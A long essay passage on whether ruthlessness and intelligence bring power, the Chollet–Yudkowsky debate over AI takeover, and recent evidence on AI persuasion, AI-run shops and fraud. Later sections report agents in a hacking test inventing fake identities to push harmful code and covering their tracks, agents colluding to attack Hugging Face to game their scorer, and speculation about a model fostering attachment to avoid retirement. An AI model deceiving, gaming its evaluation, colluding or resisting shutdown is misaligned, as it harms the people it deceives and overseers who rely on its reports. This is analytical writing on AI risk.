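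Disagreeable students did not end up with more power than agreeable ones. An extra standard deviation of disagreeableness was associated with only 0.05 standard deviations more power in the first study and 0.02 in the second, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The figure for extraversion was about 0.25 in both studies. If we treat that as a correlation, the more extraverted of two graduates would have more power about 58% of the time. Moderately disagreeable people had no more power than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones, and disagreeableness did not help more in organisations with an aggressive, political culture.

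The second study suggests why. People who intimidated others had somewhat more power, but so did people who were generous and cared about their colleagues. Disagreeable people were more intimidating and less generous, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Skilful alliance-building and competence were more strongly correlated with power than intimidation was. But the same co-workers rated both behaviour and power, so some may have assumed that a powerful colleague must be competent.

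Anderson and colleagues also had final university grades for 317 people, and these did not predict power either. This is weak evidence about intelligence. The grades correlated at only 0.27 with university entrance test scores, and everyone had got into a selective university, so range restriction would have hidden some of the effect.

The questionnaires may also have missed the most dangerous kind of ruthless person. Someone who is charming while he steals from his friends, as Madoff was, may not come across as quarrelsome or cold. The first study also left out people in organisations with fewer than five employees, which would exclude many new founders. The participants were about 38 on average, so they had time to rise further.

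Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined the results of 92 independent samples on psychopathic tendencies, which are closer to what most people mean by ruthlessness. People with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective in the role. In men, the tendencies had a weak positive relation with both outcomes, while in women they had almost no relation with becoming a leader and a negative one with effectiveness.

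Researchers on leadership usually divide psychopathic tendencies into boldness, impulsiveness and meanness (Iowa State University, 2018). Only meanness is close to ruthlessness. Boldness could account for much of the small advantage, since groups often want a leader who will decide when others hesitate. Landay and Harms suggest that boldness may also explain why leaders with moderate psychopathic tendencies seemed to do better than those with very few.

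*Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate*, by Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues, is about people who already held high office. According to Pacific Standard's *Virtue, Vice, and the U.S. Senate*, assistants watched 502 clips of speeches by 151 senators from 1989 to 1998 and looked for signs of courage, humility, lack of empathy and similar traits. The researchers found that senators who showed more virtues gained influence after taking leadership roles, while those who showed signs of psychopathy gained none or lost some. But a senator who hid his contempt well would have scored well.

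Bad behaviour by powerful people might be a result of power rather than a cause of it. Anderson and colleagues favour this explanation for nasty chief executives. *Cheating at the Top*, however, found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than holding power did.

These results can all be true even if ruthless people are common at the very top. Suppose that ruthless people have the same average power as others, but with a standard deviation 20% larger, because betrayal brings some of them a fortune and others a prison sentence. If power follows a bell curve, about one ordinary person in 32,000 would finish four ordinary standard deviations above the average, compared with about one ruthless person in 2,300. Ruthless people would be about 14 times as likely to get that far, and also 14 times as likely to finish equally far below the average. A study that compared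 averages among a few hundred graduates would find no difference. This is only a possibility, but it would fit careers like Escobar's.

### Offices and dictatorships

A company limits what a ruthless person can do, because his victims can resign, complain to his superiors, sue or warn his next employer. In the student groups that Redhead and colleagues studied, dominant people had higher rank at the start, but dominance had no clear effect on rank in later weeks. The early advantage may come partly from the measure of rank, which included being assertive. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich argue in *Dominance in Humans* that social norms, alliances among subordinates and the chance to leave limit how far anyone can get through intimidation.

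Some bosses want ruthless employees, though. UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, describes research with more than 1,200 managers. In one experiment, managers read about fictional candidates with identical qualifications. Managers who cared most about their own careers gave better ratings to the manipulative candidates. Ruthlessness may therefore help someone with an equally selfish boss, even if it puts off everyone else.

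In a dictatorship, no independent court can enforce promises between powerful people, and whoever loses a power struggle may die. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

A simple calculation shows how this changes behaviour. Suppose a leader suspects his deputy of plotting against him. Keeping a loyal deputy is worth 10 to the leader, and removing the deputy costs 5 whether he is loyal or not. If the leader keeps a deputy who is plotting, he loses *L*. Removing the deputy is better when the probability of a plot is above

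15 / (10 + *L*).

For a chief executive who would lose only his job, *L* might be 20, so he should act if the probability is above 50%. For a dictator who could lose his life, *L* might be 100, so he should act if it is above about 14%. If both put the probability at 20%, the executive should keep his deputy and the dictator should get rid of his. The dictator also has a reason to kill his deputy rather than dismiss him, since a dismissed general can come back with troops.

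However, the deputy can do the same calculation, and if he knows that the leader acts on slight suspicions, he has more reason to strike first. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible power-sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* that dictators who can't credibly promise to spare their loyal allies are always in danger of being overthrown. Beria's colleagues arrested him because they feared him, and Escobar lost many of his own people after he killed two partners. Ruthlessness therefore works best for a leader whose allies can no longer act together, as was the case for Stalin by 1937.

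This may explain why so many of the worst acts came late in these careers. Zhu's purges began 12 years after he became emperor, and Hitler was already chancellor when he had Strasser and Schleicher murdered. Zeng and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which people willingly follow someone out of respect, and their support then enables him to punish disloyal followers and outsiders. Most followers of a man like Hitler were volunteers at first, and they could later arrest people who had never agreed to obey him.

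Democratic politics probably falls between companies and dictatorships. Cameron Anderson, who led the study of graduates, told Medical Xpress (2020) that its findings don't directly apply to elections, but he expected disagreeable politicians to have more trouble keeping the alliances they need.

### What famous cases leave out

The table leaves out people who failed, and some of their rows would look almost the same as those of people who succeeded. Jamukha's would have much in common with Temüjin's, and de Soto's with Pizarro's. Comparing such pairs is more informative than looking at the totals in any column.

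Even the pairs depend on poor records, because the winning side usually wrote them. Marking an ability "decisive" also involves guessing what would have happened without it.

The table is least informative about general intelligence. Gates's university entrance score is the only test result behind any of its marks. The Swedish records include test scores, but nobody in them had power like Stalin's. Little in the surviving accounts of Genghis Khan indicates whether his IQ was 105 or 150.

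## Do human limits tell us anything about AI?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, thinks the lives of exceptionally clever people are evidence about AI. In 2017 he wrote an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems until they leave humans far behind. He argued that exceptional intelligence doesn't by itself bring proportionate power over one's circumstances. If it did, people with extremely high IQs would solve the world's great problems and take over the world, and they don't. He therefore expected an AI with a superhuman brain to achieve little more than a smart person can today.

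François Chollet, in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), agrees that intelligence alone has seldom made anyone influential. He mentions William James Sidis, who entered Harvard at 11 and later worked in minor office jobs. Sidis is weak evidence, since he avoided publicity and doesn't seem to have wanted power. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Chollet with the better-known examples of John von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Newton ran the Royal Mint and von Neumann sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, but neither came close to ruling a country. Chollet's description of humans is roughly right, and the dispute is over what it implies about AI.

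### Are humans all nearly the same?

Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that humans are "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. He argued from genetics that a complex new mental ability needs many genes that work together. If it needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, and natural selection can hardly favour such a rare combination. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species. Einstein may have had an unusually good version of the ordinary human brain, but it had no new machinery, and it was not 100 times as large or 10,000 times as fast.

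Yudkowsky adds that the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon. He also gives the example of the board game Go. No human could work out its strategy without learning from other players and then beat the world's best, but in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself.

This is a good answer to Chollet if he means that human limits are also limits for AI. But it doesn't show that a mind beyond those limits would gain power. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became the best Go player in the world without gaining any power.

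### What a wider range does to a correlation

Yudkowsky's point about similarity is a case of range restriction, and statisticians have a formula for it. Suppose ability and power correlate at *r* among humans. In a larger population, where the spread of ability is *u* times as wide, the correlation would be

*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²).

A value of 0.3 is a reasonable guess for humans, since intelligence correlates at about 0.2 with income and 0.43 with occupational status.

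| Spread of ability compared with humans | Correlation with power | Share of differences in power that ability accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.30 | 9% |
| 2 times | 0.53 | 28% |
| 5 times | 0.84 | 71% |
| 10 times | 0.95 | 91% |

In a world that also contains much abler machines, luck, money and position vary as much as before, but differences in ability become so large that they outweigh everything else. Similarly, height predicts little about which of two professional basketball teams will win, but a lot about a game between professionals and ten-year-olds. Ability could therefore correlate weakly with power among humans, but very strongly once such machines are included.

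However, the formula assumes that each extra unit of ability brings the same average gain in power at every level of ability. If the gains shrink at high levels, the correlation will be lower than 0.95, possibly much lower.

It also assumes that we can measure humans and machines on the same scale. IQ can't do this, because it ranks people against other people. An IQ of 145 means that about one person in 740 scores as high. An IQ of 400, which is 20 standard deviations above the average, is meaningless because no imaginable population would be large enough to contain such a person. An AI may also be far better than people at one task and worse at another, and then a single number would describe it badly.

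Finally, the formula treats everything besides ability as equally favourable to humans and machines, but an AI that people don't trust and that has no legal standing would start at a disadvantage.

Even if we accept all these assumptions, a correlation of 0.95 measures how reliably the abler party has more power, not how much more. With a slope of 0.3, an AI 20 standard deviations above the average human in ability would be 6 standard deviations above the average in power (0.3 × 20). On a bell curve, about one person in a billion gets that far, or about eight people alive today. That would be extraordinary power for a machine, but not a decisive strategic advantage, since presidents and dictators already have as much and can't dominate the world.

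### Do the gains continue?

The levelling-off among Swedish top earners does not establish that the slope flattens, because Keuschnigg and colleagues calculated the average ability of men at each level of income, while the formula needs the average income of men at each level of ability. If luck produces most of the very highest incomes, the top earners will be only moderately clever, even if each extra IQ point raises a man's expected income by the same amount.

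*Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that in Finland the relation between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top when calculated in either direction. But no test of humans can show what happens at 10 or 20 standard deviations above the mean.

Games are one of the few areas where we can see what happens beyond the human range. In chess, Elo ratings predict that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about ten times as much, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, which is a ratio of 100,000 to one. Users of a chess forum guess that amateur play is 400 to 2,800 points above random moves. So humans don't seem nearly identical at chess, even compared with the gap between random and amateur play. Programs took about 40 years to cross the human range,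 from amateur play in the 1950s to world-champion level in 1997.

Yudkowsky could reply that most of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from practice, so their brains may still be very similar. Chess also supports him because the programs kept improving after 1997, with no plateau just above the human level. The best programs are now perhaps 800 rating points above the best human, although they play humans too rarely for an exact comparison. At that gap, the human should score about one point in a hundred games. Go programs went from losing to professionals to beating all of them within a few years.

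But chess is unusually favourable to the cleverer side. Both players start with the same pieces, the rules never change, and nobody can refuse to play. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people about power, because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. Even in chess, a handicap reduces the cleverer side's advantage. Programs built to start without their queen can still beat many club players, but a grandmaster with time to think should win. Cortés and Stalin also started on unequal terms with their opponents.

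### Which abilities does AI training improve?

Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" in the broad sense, and on If Anyone Builds It they count even a soldier's ability to aim a rifle as intelligence. This might seem to make it true by definition that intelligence brings power.

The claim could turn out to be false, because a mind could excel at everything minds do and still be powerless. Money, office, legal rights and luck are not mental abilities, and several of the men in the earlier table would have failed without them. The officers in Madrid, for example, would have ignored a stranger on the telephone, however persuasive he was.

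The broad sense of "intelligence" causes a different problem. The argument for an AI takeover is that AI systems will become much more intelligent than humans, and that this will give them power over humans. Much of the evidence that AI is becoming more intelligent comes from mathematics, programming and other tasks that are easy to grade. But the claim that intelligence brings power is most convincing when "intelligence" also includes persuasion, leadership and cunning. If the word means something different in each claim, the conclusion doesn't follow.

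Patel's main objection is that companies make their systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has, but he doubts whether current training produces them.

In humans, different mental abilities go together to some extent. The Swedish army's two scores correlated at 0.34, so a man three standard deviations above average in reasoning would be about one above average in the interview. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI systems, which don't have human genes or a human upbringing, and only testing them can settle it. It could be lower, because developers don't grade coding systems on social skills, or higher, because language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, including speeches, negotiations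 and accounts of successful frauds. A reader who replied to Patel on the EA Forum thought the right training data could give one system both a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feeling for people.

### How far ahead can a planner see?

Barak and Edelman accept that AI may come to process information far better than people do, but they think this helps less as plans get longer. They compare it with weather forecasting, where complicated models are much better than simple ones over a few days but no better than the seasonal average after a few weeks.

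If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather twice as precisely makes the forecast useful for two more days. Measuring it a thousand times as precisely, which is about ten doublings, adds only about 20 days. If errors in political and business forecasts grow the same way, an enormous advantage in intelligence would let a planner predict only a little further ahead than its rivals.

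The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock similarly advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions so uncertain that nothing beats guessing, because effort improves forecasts only on the questions in between. Barak and Edelman think engineering and medicine are in this middle zone, while running a company or a country is mostly too uncertain. They note that Swedish doctors scored higher than chief executives and politicians. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

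That last step sets too high a standard, because the top 0.1% would supply half of all leaders only if they were nearly 1,000 times as likely as other people to become leaders, as in the example of the imaginary country. Barak and Edelman make a better argument in a footnote. Chief executives earn so much that companies can afford to hire cleverer people, and presumably would if it raised profits.

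Barak and Edelman also imagine two ways a company could use AI. An "AI advisor" recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains it in terms people can check. An "AI CEO" follows a strategy so intricate that nobody can say why it is good, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that depend on millions of possible continuations. The company would have to trust the AI CEO blindly for years, and they doubt that any sensible board would. They therefore think a misaligned AI would have to beat people with their own AI tools, not people alone. Grace gives a similar example from art. An AI agent that made pictures in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator.

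Chess is a discouraging precedent for such partnerships. Barak and Edelman mention that in the 1990s and 2000s, a human and a program together could consistently beat a program alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero made programs much stronger, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. The same could happen in business if AI systems became better than people at judging the advice. Grace also expects AI agents to keep an advantage in fast-changing situations, where consulting a human takes too long.

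A more serious weakness of their argument is that gaining power may not require long plans. If two traders start with the same sum and one's money grows by 1% a week more than the other's, after ten years he has about 177 times as much, without ever planning more than a week ahead. In practice, rivals would copy him and large sums would be harder to invest. But Temüjin and Zhu Yuanzhang also rose one victory at a time, and neither could have foreseen the whole route. An agent can also reduce uncertainty by acting. Stalin did not need to predict how provincial secretaries would vote once he could transfer the ones who opposed him.

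Extra ability is also worth more in some tasks than in others. Grace calls the room for improvement above the human level "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, since any careful adult can avoid losing. Fork design has little, because even a brilliant designer can't make a fork twice as good. Competitions often have plenty, because a small lead over an opponent can be enough to win. But if both sides use AI, their gains may cancel out, as when a better prosecutor faces a better defence lawyer.

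### When other people don't cooperate

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus says he thinks the biggest obstacle for a clever planner is other people. He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for everything that goes wrong when people carry out a plan. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a few advisers and relied on his secret services to tell him how Ukrainians would react. Informants, spies and senior officers each passed on what their superiors wanted to hear, so he badly underestimated the resistance.

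This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could predict and steer millions of people from a distance. People also learn to exploit systems meant to control them. Elkus describes Uber and Lyft drivers who coordinated to trigger higher fares. An AI that relied on internet data would have to deal with fake users, fake clicks and text from other AI systems.

But Putin's problem came partly from fear, since nobody around him could safely contradict him. An AI that read the original reports would depend less on frightened subordinates. Friction also obstructs people trying to stop an AI, as it obstructed the SEC when two teams of its examiners investigated Madoff without knowing about each other. Elkus accepts that his objections don't decisively refute the stories of AI takeover.

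### Individual brains and shared culture

It isn't clear that individual intelligence explains the gap between humans and other animals, which Chollet's critics often use as evidence. Grace thinks humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. Barak and Edelman make the same point about science. Newton was not necessarily cleverer than Archimedes, but he could use what others had discovered in the centuries between them.

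If this is right, a single AI that is somewhat cleverer than any human would not produce the achievements of a whole society. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, in which about 100,000 people spent several years building the first atomic bombs, even with someone as clever as von Neumann working on it. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good.

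*The intelligence explosion revisited* uses the word "techne" for the ability to solve problems with tools as well as with the brain. Human techne has grown enormously while human intelligence has hardly changed. Techne also varies more between people than intelligence does, so machines would probably overtake people gradually, starting with those who have the fewest tools.

A stronger version of this argument treats language as the only large difference between humans and other apes. Language lets people accumulate knowledge, but a species can acquire language only once. AI systems already have it, so they could not gain the same advantage over us by a similar step. Supporters point to children who grew up without human contact and seemed to solve problems little better than animals do. These children are poor evidence, because many suffered severe neglect and some may have had disabilities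 from birth. MIRI adds that the part of the brain that handles vision also develops badly without light, even though much of what makes sight possible is in the brain itself. No chimpanzee has learned a full human language, however much it was taught, so human culture depends on something in individual human brains.

Patel also argues from groups, but he compares countries. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ matters far more for a nation's prosperity than for a person's income, because people in smarter societies save and cooperate more. The data on national IQ are poor. The best-known collection, in Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen's *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), gave figures for 185 countries but had test results for only 81. Lynn and Vanhanen estimated the rest from nearby countries. Many of the tests covered small or unrepresentative groups. Lynn and Vanhanen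 put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, while Jelte Wicherts and colleagues put it at around 80 in a 2010 review. Better schools and nutrition also raise test scores, so national wealth may be a cause of high scores as well as a result.

Patel's conclusion doesn't depend on these figures. He expects companies run by AI systems to beat their competitors in ordinary ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

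### Many copies of one mind

The argument from culture is reassuring only if AI systems are like individual people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a director of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could be dangerous without being smarter than humans, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

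The number of copies that could run for a year is

training operations / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year).

If training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, the computing used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. Both inputs are guesses, and if each were wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate could be 100 times too high or too low. But even three million skilled workers would be a larger workforce than almost any company has.

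Copies of an AI system could also learn faster as a group. A human expert takes decades to train and dies with most of what she knows, while an AI company can copy a trained system in minutes. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that computer chips switch much faster than brain cells fire, so machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. Barak disagreed with Chollet about this in 2017. He thought that simulating even average humans would speed up science if enough of them ran fast enough. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating.

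Human groups often combine their members' abilities badly. In 1999, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against thousands of people, who voted on each move over the internet with advice from young chess masters. Kasparov won, which Yudkowsky takes as evidence that many brains joined only by speech and writing can lose to one slightly better brain. But the game lasted four months and was very close, even though most of the voters were much weaker than Kasparov, so it also shows that pooling helps.

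Speed helps less when the work involves more than thinking. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. When half the time goes on building or waiting, even infinitely fast thinking can only halve the total. Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers' brains 1,000 times as fast might speed up AI progress 50-fold. On this formula, that implies that thinking takes up about 98% of the time. The share was far smaller in the Manhattan Project, which spent more than four-fifths of its money on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Software, fraud and persuasion need much less construction, so fast copies would have the greatest advantage there.

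Copies of an AI system might also be more loyal to each other than human partners are. Escobar killed two of his own partners, and Stalin's allies helped him destroy one another. Copies with the same goals would have less reason to cheat or inform on each other. But we don't know whether they would keep the same goals after doing different work. A trick that fools one copy would also probably fool them all.

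The companies and governments that own the computers would also decide how many copies run and whether the copies can communicate. Kraus suggests having cheap language models read the systems' messages for signs of a plot. He also expects that a superintelligence might have to defeat humans and billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side, and that the AI systems might cooperate with each other and exclude us.

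## What AI systems have shown of these abilities

Kraus and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI agents would side with people or with each other, but neither had a large example to draw on. In July 2026 about 700 agents jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face without permission. By then researchers had also measured how well AI systems persuade people, and several businesses had let AI systems run shops. In each case it matters how well the system did, who chose its goal, and what it still had when the test or incident ended. What a system keeps can help it later, as when Temüjin kept the warriors he won and used them in his next war.

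### Persuading strangers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a leading AI model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

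The human persuaders included the 87 people who had done best in a tournament of 1,154, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

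| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell which ones were false.

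Talking with an AI about a policy is different from hearing Hitler speak in a beer hall. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. This complicates Mercier's argument that persuasion mostly works on people who already lean the speaker's way. But it may still fit his view that people want reasons, since the AI gave dozens of them.

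An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes one AI more persuasive than another, using 19 models and 76,977 people. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

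The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change the participant's mind most. This raised a small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching that of a much larger model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on what developers train for, as Patel's argument would suggest, but they can train for it cheaply.

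### From a changed opinion to a follower

In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

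People who use a chatbot regularly might stay persuaded. Suppose each conversation shifts someone's opinion by *e* points, a share *k* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, and the effects simply add up. After many conversations, the total shift just after each one approaches

*e* / (1 − *k*).

If each conversation shifts a person's opinion by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives from month to month, someone who talks to the AI monthly would end up about 17 points from their original opinion after each conversation and about 7 points from it before the next. This assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up. Nobody knows whether they do, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the question for future work.

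Their fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7. When the participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

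Jim Jones had years to turn listeners into followers. In the experiments, the researchers chose the AI's position, wrote its instructions and paid the participants. The results don't show that an AI could use such conversations to build a group that follows its orders for months.

Unlike Jones, an AI can hold as many of these conversations at once as its owner will pay for. But people still have to agree to talk to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of people a persuader reaches may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

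### Users who protested at a chatbot's retirement

Some people became devoted to GPT-4o outside any research study. It was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024, and many users liked its warmth. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Altman wrote that the attachment felt stronger than people's attachment to earlier kinds of technology, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

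*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent a small and vocal group.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Some users planned demonstrations outside the company's headquarters (PiunikaWeb, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it. Only about 2% of the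 posts with interpretable content were mainly about alternatives. These shares are approximate because Wu used a language model to classify the posts.

If the 0.1% refers to all of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, several hundred thousand people were choosing GPT-4o every day, far more than ever followed Jones or Asahara. But each talked to it separately, and users, not the model, organised the campaign. OpenAI also controlled which model they talked to, whereas nobody could replace Jones while he spoke over the loudspeakers at Jonestown. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch an emotional conversation to a different model midway, regardless of which one the user had selected.

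The first protest by its admirers kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. An AI that wanted to stay in use might deliberately encourage such feelings. GPT-4o's case is not evidence that an AI could coordinate its admirers, or that they would hold out against a company determined to switch it off.

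### Fake identities and a maintainer who refused

AISI discovered a case of deceit by accident in July 2026, while testing seven models' hacking skills on simulated networks. It had given the AI agents access to the internet and switched off some of the models' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of them.

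In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who checks proposed changes, to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

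AISI gave the agent the goal of solving the test but never told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the agent think it could not succeed by permitted means, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was fictional. The incident is therefore good evidence that an AI can deceive people to reach a goal without being told to, but weaker evidence that it would knowingly harm someone.

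Unlike Madoff, the people the agent invented had no reputation, and the agent was using them to try to fool someone whose job was to check strangers' work. No AI in these tests had to keep up a false identity for years while the people it deceived told each other what they knew.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, also came from a hacking test. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI.

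Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They wanted to trick the program that would score their work, and hoped to learn more about it from data held by Hugging Face. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time quickly joined in.

The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One decided to delegate, and at its most active it gave out about a tenth of all the assignments. Other agents in turn passed on parts of their work. They agreed on signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop, though these did not prevent every conflict. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard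 to take part.

About 95% of the agents were copies of a single OpenAI research model, so the incident supports the idea that copies of an AI would cooperate more readily than people do. But their shared goal was narrow, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had already been trained to collaborate. That training might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions.

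The agents formed an organisation without being told to, but they relied on OpenAI for the computers they ran on. By the morning of 12 July, many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Temüjin rebuilt his following after defeats, but these agents did not show that they could keep an organisation going after the test that created them ended.

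### Running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It found suppliers and set prices but lost money, and Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". Employees had talked it into selling cubes of tungsten, an expensive metal, for almost nothing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

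In the second trial, with newer models and better tools, Claudius expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reported that it had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. But it was still easy to manipulate. People also quickly manipulated the AI in a similar machine that *The Wall Street Journal* tried in its newsroom, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

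Andon Labs, the start-up that worked with Anthropic on these trials, then signed a three-year lease on a full-sized shop in San Francisco and gave control of the shop to an AI agent called Luna. According to Blooloop, Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, then advertised for staff, interviewed them by phone and hired them. Luna also ordered too many candles, judging by the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Early on, the shop had made only about $2,000 in sales.

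Luna had power in the ordinary sense, since people came to work when it hired them. But it had this power because Andon Labs delegated it, much as a company gives a manager authority over staff. None of these trials tested whether an AI could keep a business that its owners wanted to take back.

### Fraud and money of its own

AI already makes fraud cheaper. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% clicked on a link in a deceptive email that an AI had researched and written by itself. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while only 12% clicked on a link in ordinary junk mail. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of them above $500,000. In that case, as in the theft from Arup, a human chose to commit the crime and stood to collect the money.

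A few AI systems have had money in their names. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X. The chatbot then promoted a cryptocurrency created by strangers, and gifts of this currency made the chatbot's holdings worth more than $1 million on paper. But Andy Ayrey, who built the chatbot, controlled the account.

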